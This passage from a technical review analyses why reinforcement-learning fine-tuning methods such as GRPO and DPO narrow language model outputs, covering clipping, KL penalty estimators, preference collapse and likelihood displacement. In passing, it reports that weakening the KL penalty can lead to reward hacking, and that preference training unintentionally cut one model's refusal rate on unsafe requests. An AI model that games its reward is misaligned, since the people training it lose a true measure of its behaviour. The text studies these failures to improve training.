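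Clipping did not harm calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. They repeated the synthetic test with ten updates per batch and clipping limits as tight as 0.001, and the error stayed at 0.239 for GRPO and at or below 0.008 for the other methods. This is compatible with the entropy results, because clipping can change how quickly a policy stops sampling alternatives without changing the probability it finally outputs.

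### Clip-higher as a remedy

If the upper limit lowers entropy, raising it should slow the loss. The developers of DAPO, an open training system released in 2025, had already found by experiment that it does. Their method, known as clip-higher, raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. Hao, Wang and colleagues confirmed that raising the upper limit can slow or even reverse the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit makes the fall worse.

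Park and colleagues tested the extreme versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three training runs for each setting. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests, in percent.

| Clipping | pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), with about the same average accuracy. Most of the gain came from the AIME competitions, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2 percent on the 2024 problems and from 22.8 to 29.1 percent on the 2025 problems. Pass@32 fell slightly on the easier MATH-500 test, but the three runs differed widely. The loss from removing the lower limit was within the variation between runs.

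Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model with 15 combinations of limits. Across these settings, pass@32 correlated strongly with entropy, but average accuracy did not. But when they tightened the lower limit too far, from 0.2 to 0.1, entropy grew out of control at all three upper limits they tried.

Clip-higher is also a partial remedy by design, because it restores updates to rare tokens in correct responses, but updates to likely tokens in those responses still reduce entropy. Making only one update per batch avoids clipping bias, since every probability ratio then equals 1 and clipping never takes effect. This may partly explain why GRPO kept higher entropy with one update per batch than with two in the OPO experiments.

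### Estimating the KL penalty

GRPO computes its KL penalty with a low-variance estimate called K3. The direct estimate, called K1, is the plain log-ratio. Developers can subtract either one from the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does.

The table again uses a policy that picks the good response with probability 0.8 and a reference model that picks it half the time. It gives the mean and variance of the penalty's gradient for a single sampled response without a baseline. The true gradient is 0.22. The last column gives the results of Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with each version.

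| Estimate and place | Mean gradient | Variance | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | 0.07 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0.16 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | 0.04 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.30 | 0.20 | Stable |

The gradient of GRPO's version is wrong on average and three times as noisy as the unbiased one, even though the estimate itself has low variance. K3 in the reward has the lowest gradient variance of the four, but in this example its average gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so using it amounts to training with no penalty and some added noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this noise caused the instability.

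"Collapse" in these experiments means that the model's scores on mathematics problems crashed, so the collapsed runs are not evidence about mode collapse.

The bias is also easy to fix. Shah and colleagues show that putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point to a third estimate, $\tfrac12(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))^2$, often called K2. It gives a biased estimate of the penalty's size, but differentiating it gives an unbiased gradient for a single decision. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2.

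For the diversity question, the important case is K3 in the loss, because it is both common and stable. Tang and Munos show that, for a single decision, it penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With the two distributions swapped, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The swapped penalty becomes very large when the policy almost stops producing something that the reference model often produces. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The intended objective favours the better response by about 22,000 to 1, but the swapped version favours it by only about 20 to 1. In this case, the biased gradient leads to a more varied policy.

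Shah and colleagues also found that entropy stayed lower with the unbiased K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, on both mathematics and college biology questions. The unbiased version produced more accurate models too. With Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science subjects outside the training data. Shah and colleagues did not establish whether the differences in entropy and accuracy were related.

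Using K3 in the loss instead of a correct gradient estimate may matter little when the policy stays close to its reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$, and both methods achieved about the same reward for a given KL divergence. The difference was large when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 reduced it only slightly.

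### The reach of the bias explanation

Bias explains why methods with similar baselines can behave differently. RLOO and GRPO both compare a response with others to the same prompt, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. On questions with random outcomes, only GRPO produces extreme forecasts, and this division is the cause. But bias can also preserve variety. The lower clipping limit protects rare tokens, and using the K3 estimator of KL divergence in the loss appears to keep entropy higher. Removing every source of bias would discard both.

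Some loss of entropy also remains after the harmful bias is removed. Removing the upper clipping limit made entropy rise with random rewards, but entropy still fell with real rewards. Park and colleagues attribute this fall to training suppressing incorrect lines of reasoning. DPO has no group normalization, ratio clipping or sampled KL penalty, so biases from these sources cannot explain any loss of diversity in models trained with DPO alone.

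## The view that the objective itself demands concentration

Even an algorithm that followed the exact gradient, without noise or bias, could end with a narrow policy if such a policy maximizes the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this often happens at ordinary settings. They start from an exact formula for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective.

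### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Dividing the last denominator by its sum over all responses, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

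The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. DPO's loss comes from the same formula, although training on fixed pairs raises further problems.

Because $Z$ cancels, the odds between two responses at the optimum are simple:

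$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is small, a slight difference in score can make the optimal policy choose one response almost every time. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher. The optimal policy favours the higher-scoring response by about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$, and about $10^{43}$ to 1 at $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting.

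*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy, which therefore cannot become deterministic. This is true, but at odds of 22,000 to 1 a user would almost never see the second response. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, reduces those odds to about 150 to 1 when the bonus and the penalty both have weight $\beta=0.01$.

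### Divided preferences

Differences in reward often reflect disagreement among people. If 60 percent of labelers prefer response A to response B, an accurate reward model scores A higher by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The optimal policy's odds of choosing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows how often the optimal policy would choose A.

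| Reference model's probability of A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

Among these cases, the policy reproduces the 60–40 split only when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. A reference model that favours B can make B the usual answer even though most people prefer A. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy nearly always gives the majority's choice.

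Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed this mismatch and called its extreme form, in which the policy almost entirely ignores the minority's preference, preference collapse. Even a slim majority can produce it. If 51 percent of people prefer A and the reference model is neutral, the optimal policy chooses A 98 percent of the time at $\beta=0.01$, and always if there is no KL penalty. This happens even with a perfect reward model. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the mismatch.

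Whether the mismatch is a defect depends on the task. For someone who wants the single most preferred response, concentration is the right result. But Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that always outputs the majority's favourite is little help. Reproducing people's preferences on a factual question would also reproduce their mistakes, so Xiao and colleagues ask for it only on prompts without a single correct answer.

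Their repair, called preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a new term $R(\pi(y))$. The aim is to make the optimal policy

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}},$$

under which the odds between two responses equal the odds that a person prefers one to the other. To find $R$, they set the derivative of the average of $r+R$ to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives

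$$r(y)+\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=\text{constant}.$$

Under the desired policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant, so the derivative of $\pi R$ must be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms containing $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not affect which policy is best, and the average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy. Preference matching therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

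With the reference model removed, the entropy term rewarded the policy for spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is usually low for natural text.) Xiao and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for responses that do not resemble natural language.

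With this change, the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences was 0.68, compared with 1.16 for standard RLHF. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 1.57, compared with 2.23. The match was better but far from exact, and the reward model's preferences may differ from those of the people it represents.

### Equally good responses

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor in their odds is 1. If A is nine times as likely as B under the reference model, it is also nine times as likely under the optimal policy, at every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because weakening the penalty never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

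This second cause preserves an existing imbalance without adding to it. Suppose the reference model gives 9 percent probability to correct answer A, 1 percent to correct answer B and 90 percent to wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives A about 90 percent and B about 10 percent. The wrong answers almost disappear, but the correct ones are as varied as before, since A is still nine times as likely as B.

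The same reasoning applies to pass@k. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy is at least as likely as the reference model to solve any given problem, so its pass@k cannot be lower for any number of attempts. The optimum therefore cannot explain a drop in pass@k on the training problems. On new problems, pass@k may fall because what the model learned transfers badly.

The objective could still be responsible if the network cannot represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small $\beta$ then favours the most accurate policy the network can represent, however narrow it is. Suppose a broad policy is 99 percent accurate and spreads its correct responses evenly over $N$ answers that are equally likely under the reference model, while a narrow policy is 99.9 percent accurate but gives only one of those answers. If $\beta$ is small enough,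 the narrow policy scores higher on the objective.

Narrowing adds about $\log N$ to the KL divergence, so the narrow policy scores higher if $0.009>\beta\log N$. At $\beta=0.01$, this holds only for two answers. At $\beta=0.001$, it holds for up to about 8,000 answers, so optimizing the objective could eliminate thousands of correct answers to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and how often it occurs in large language models is unknown.

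### MARA: changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that the optimal policy spreads evenly over all good responses. In each batch, the algorithm finds the responses that score above a threshold. It takes the one with the highest probability under the reference model as its anchor, $z$, and gives every good response $y$ the reward

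$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses become equally likely. In the 9-to-1 example with $\beta=0.1$, A keeps its reward of 1 and B receives 1.22, which makes the odds even.

The developer has to choose the threshold, and MARA ignores differences in reward above it. The optimal policy also spreads probability evenly over individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a hundred acceptable wordings would get a hundred times the probability of an idea with only one.

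The test on open-ended requests used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with a reward model on user conversations. The trained model wrote ten responses to each prompt in a separate set, and a different reward model scored them. "Distinct kinds" is an estimate of how many different ideas the ten responses contain.

| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
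| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with the usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with the KL penalty reversed | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA earned higher rewards than GRPO and RLOO. The gain in the number of distinct kinds is less certain, because the largest, 0.74 over RLOO, is about twice its standard error. Neither version recovered the embedding distance that the model lost in training. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than an established method (6,834 against 6,569) with the same 10,000 evaluations, but the molecules were not more varied in structure.

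### The direction of the KL penalty

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL divergence, which is reputed to settle on one mode, while forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is reputed to cover all of them.

This intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so minimizing reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match both peaks, so both divergences are zero at the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the direction of the KL penalty also changes the optimal policy, which is why GRPO's K3 estimate can lead to a more varied policy.

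With forward KL, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$ gives odds of about 200 to 1, compared with $10^{43}$ to 1 under reverse KL. But more than 90 percent of 16-sample sets would still contain only the favoured response. Both KL directions preserve a 9-to-1 ratio between equally rewarded responses.

The strength of the penalty can matter more than its direction. In one of their examples, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model makes the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as likely. With the usual penalty, the optimal policy gives them equal probability when the penalty's strength, $\beta$, is about 0.13. Above that value, the lower-scoring response is more likely. At $\beta=0.01$, the higher-scoring response is about ten billion times as likely as the other.

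Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless identify reverse KL as a main cause of falling pass@k, and their alternative did better in experiments. They drew eight answers to each training question from the starting model. On questions that model usually answered correctly, they applied no reward and trained the policy to keep giving the model's correct answers, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric divergence related to KL. On the other questions, they used the reward with no penalty.

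The table shows results, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. The training questions were like those in BIRD, while Spider is a separate set of database questions. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests that the model was not trained on.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
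| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Their method, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Their method, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16, as GX-Chen and colleagues would expect. The large differences on the other tests may come more from rehearsal than from the direction of the penalty, since Li, Zhou and colleagues also changed which questions carried a penalty and kept training the model on its own earlier correct answers. Rehearsal is a well-known way to stop a network from forgetting skills.

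Loosening the penalty also has drawbacks. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken, remove or replace it, and reports that they can raise pass@k but often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1.

### Expected reward without a penalty

If there is no KL penalty and several answers earn the full reward, every way of dividing the probability among those answers is optimal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training will collapse onto one of them anyway. They consider a policy with one parameter per outcome that follows the exact gradient. The odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

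$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ its advantage. Of two equally good outcomes, the likelier one gets the larger update, which increases its lead.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the odds between two answers grow exponentially even when their rewards are equal. This overstates the speed, because the advantages of the good answers shrink as the wrong answers disappear. In the earlier example of two correct answers, where A has 60 percent of the probability and B has 20, A's lead grows from 3:1 to about 10:1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent. Tripling the lead again takes roughly ten times as much training.

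The objective is also not quite the cause of A's growing lead, since a policy that always gives A earns no more than one that alternates between A and B. The lead grows because training follows the ordinary gradient, and the natural policy gradient would keep it at 3 to 1.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. A policy that follows the exact gradient then settles where probability is proportional to reward, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely. In practice, the algorithm estimates each probability by counting how many sampled responses reach that outcome. If six of eight responses reach outcome A and two reach B, and both outcomes earn a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 for A and 4 for B.

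The method works best with right-or-wrong rewards and outcomes that a program can count. It is less suitable for reward models, because only the differences between their scores have meaning. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but could make the target distribution almost uniform.

Sinha and colleagues tested it on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model found a larger share of the valid answers than it did with GRPO: 44 percent rather than 16 for causal graphs, 90 rather than 32 for three-dimensional structures, and 61 rather than 9.5 for logical expressions. The gain depended on having enough responses to count, and with only four per group the model found 18 percent of the causal graphs.

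In a separate grid test, two goals had the same reward, but 35 routes led to the first and only 7 to the second. A policy that used every route equally often would have reached the first goal five times as often as the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100 percent of the time, despite an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept visiting both goals at similar rates, but it used only a few routes.

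### Training stops before the optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end after unlimited updates, and real runs stop much sooner. Suppose two responses start equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds between them. With a step size of 1 and the exact reward gradient, the policy needs about 130 updates to favour the better response by 9 to 1. It needs more than 200,000 to reach the optimum at $\beta=0.01$, which is 22,000 to 1, because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. After a few hundred updates, the odds depend more on the step size and the length of training than on $\beta$.

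Early developers did not always keep $\beta$ fixed either. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work on RLHF for language models set a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised $\beta$ when the policy moved too far from the reference model and lowered it when the policy stayed too close. This steers the policy toward a chosen distance from the reference model rather than toward the optimum for a preset $\beta$.

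The objective matters even when training stops early. Xiao and colleagues note that a shorter run still moves towards a skewed target, so stopping early reduces the mismatch with people's preferences but cannot remove it. When rewards differ, the objective also determines which response gains probability on average.

When responses earn equal rewards, however, training can end up far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. The starting model favoured 1, and the optimal policy would have kept the same odds, but across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most, but not all, settled on 1, and any that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

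A likely reason is that the KL penalty does little to restore the reference model's odds once training has disturbed them. Suppose both numbers earn a reward of 1, the policy picks each half the time, and the reference model gives the number 1 a probability of 73 percent. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty's average gradient towards the reference odds is only 0.00025. Without a baseline, the noise from a single sampled response is 2,000 times as large. A baseline of 1 removes this noise, so the penalty can slowly restore the original odds. GX-Chen and colleagues did not compare estimators in this experiment, but a lower-variance estimator should help the policy keep both answers in such a case.

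## The view that fixed preference pairs narrow the policy

DPO avoids the noise of sampled responses because it computes its gradient from stored pairs. The remaining randomness comes from which pairs fall into each batch and how people labeled them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage over methods such as GRPO, but add that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward. The policy also does not explore during training, so it gets no feedback on responses outside the dataset. If the pairs cover only a small part of what the policy could write, training may narrow it even if the gradient has low variance.

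### The DPO loss and gradient

At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the rewards of two responses determine the odds between them. Turning that formula around gives the reward gap in terms of probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in place of the optimal one, which gives the margin

$$m_\theta=\beta\,\big[u_\theta(y_w)-u_\theta(y_l)\big],\qquad u_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

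They then used this margin where the reward-model loss has the difference in scores. The DPO loss for one pair and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m_\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient. The bracketed term is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the pair's weight. The weight starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, it is about 0.007.

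$\beta$ scales the update and sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 5 means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. This is less extreme than it looks for long responses. If each response has 200 tokens, a 13 percent rise in the probability of each preferred token and a 12 percent fall for each rejected one is enough.

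The margin measures change from the reference model, so a large margin does not mean that the policy will write the preferred response. If the reference model gives that response a probability of $10^{-30}$, multiplying it by $5\times10^{21}$ raises it to only $5\times10^{-9}$, yet the pair has almost stopped affecting training. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) argues that the weight vanishes for preferred responses that the reference model would practically never produce. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so this cannot be true at the start of training, but the weight can vanish long before the response becomes likely.

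### Why a consistent winner has no finite optimum

If the same response wins every comparison in a pair, the loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. The winner's probability cannot exceed 1, so the margin can grow without limit only if the loser's probability goes to zero. This is true for every positive $\beta$. With two responses, a reference model that gives them equal probability, and $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.01 already requires odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1 in favor of the winner.

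When labelers disagree about a pair, for example by splitting 60–40, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin, which gives the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF. But a dataset with one label per pair records a 60–40 preference as if it were unanimous. It also records a tie as an arbitrary win, and DPO then widens the margin without limit between two equally good responses. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes variants of DPO that treat such pairs as ties.

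A reward model trained on the same labels has the same kind of loss, but in practice it gives finite scores, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO loses an important source of regularization by removing the reward model and may converge to deterministic choices. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

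Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the same log-ratios $u_\theta$ but replaces the DPO loss with a squared one:

$$\left(u_\theta(y_w)-u_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This loss rises again if the policy overshoots the target. At $\beta=0.1$ with a neutral reference model, the target odds are 148 to 1. These odds are finite, but a user would still rarely see the losing response.

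### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start at 40 percent and all other responses share the remaining 20 percent. If training lowers the preferred response to 20 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The other responses now have 79 percent of the probability, although the preference data contains no judgments of their quality.

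Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because responses share a neural network's parameters. If each response had its own parameter, a DPO update would always make the preferred response more likely. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden state, and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector lines up with the hidden state. Training the network to prefer one token over another moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector.

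A simplified one-dimensional case, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, shows where the probability can go. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1. The score of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models that they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless, as when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as a lower-case "yes".

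In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They traced the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden states, which they measure with

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the sum of the hidden states over a response. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop, and did so more effectively than adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

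Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both responses fell. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO wrongly assigns high rewards to responses missing from the dataset and moves probability to them.

Sampling from the policy can catch such errors. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that DPO had trouble keeping to a required output format when $\beta$ was low. GRPO trained on the policy's own outputs, so it penalized any formatting error immediately.

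### ECHO: collapse onto a single token

Displaced probability can also end up on a single token. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found that preference training shifts a model's final hidden states by nearly the same vector at every position, in both preferred and rejected responses. This shift changes the two responses' scores by similar amounts, so a loss that depends on the difference between them barely penalizes it. In four runs that collapsed, the shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference by no more than 2.7.

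The shift also favours any token whose vector points the same way. The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four driving decisions, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. After 504 steps, the model picked the best decision in 99.5 percent of new lists. But 89 percent of the probability displaced by training had moved to one obscure token, "textt", and nearly every sample repeated it.

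Further tests suggest that the shift helps cause the collapse. Adding it to the untrained model's hidden states reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100 percent to zero.

Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in this way when trained with a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model, but DPO did not cause collapse. The table compares Llama-2-7B models trained with different losses on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that also averages over tokens and uses no reference model. The third column gives the margin per token at which the loss almost stops pushing the two responses apart. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred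 the trained model's response to the base model's.

| Loss | Training length | Margin per token (nats) | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Usual | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | Usual | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Triple | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | Triple | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

A reference model did not prevent the collapse. DPO avoided it because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which spreads the required margin over hundreds of tokens.

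Li, Javanmardi and colleagues prevented the collapse by subtracting the shared shift when computing the loss on rejected responses. They also penalized the size of the shift, its effect on the most favoured tokens, or both. With these changes, none of four base models collapsed at training lengths that had previously caused collapse. Ranking accuracy on new pairs stayed between 94 and 96 percent.

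Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked new preference pairs more accurately tended to produce responses that scored lower on a reward model. The rank correlation was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with a second. The runs differed in their losses and settings, so the correlation does not show that better ranking itself lowers quality. The runs that ranked best had also moved the most probability away from tokens that were likely under the base model.

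A model that repeats "textt" is the result of a failed training run, not mode collapse, but the experiments show that probability can concentrate drastically without noise from sampled responses. Fixed pairs alone are not enough to cause this, since DPO trained on the same pairs without collapsing.

### DivPO: changing which pairs the policy learns from

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how pairs are chosen. Developers often generate several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, instead pairs the rarest response among those with scores close to the best, as the preferred one, with the most common among those with scores close to the worst, as the rejected one. A response counts as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words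 seldom appear in the other responses, or if another language model judges it the most distinctive.

In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The starting model named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. For each model, the table gives the number of distinct values as a percentage of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, from 10,000 samples. The online runs used new pairs made from the current policy's responses.

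| Training | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| DivPO, rarity by word frequency | 45.0 | 54.1 |
| DivPO, rarity by model probability | 45.7 | 46.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 45.6 percent more diversity is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO, which scored 54.1, and online DPO, which scored 8.5. The starting model scored 24.1, but less than half of its outputs were valid, compared with 99 percent for DPO. A smaller set of valid outputs usually contains fewer repeats, so the drop from 24.1 to 20.4 under offline DPO may not be a real loss of diversity.

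When the task was to choose five keywords for a story, DivPO's responses contained 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO's but scored 6.4 percent lower on quality. On general instructions, one DivPO setting produced 46 percent more distinct words than DPO and had a slightly higher win rate, 42.3 percent compared with 41.3 percent.

These results suggest that pair selection can greatly affect diversity even when the loss stays the same. A low-noise offline loss can evidently still produce varied outputs. However, DivPO also rewards rarity directly, which would probably increase variety whatever had caused the narrowing. The researchers did not measure gradient variance, so their experiments cannot rule out that it contributed.

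### Online and offline training compared

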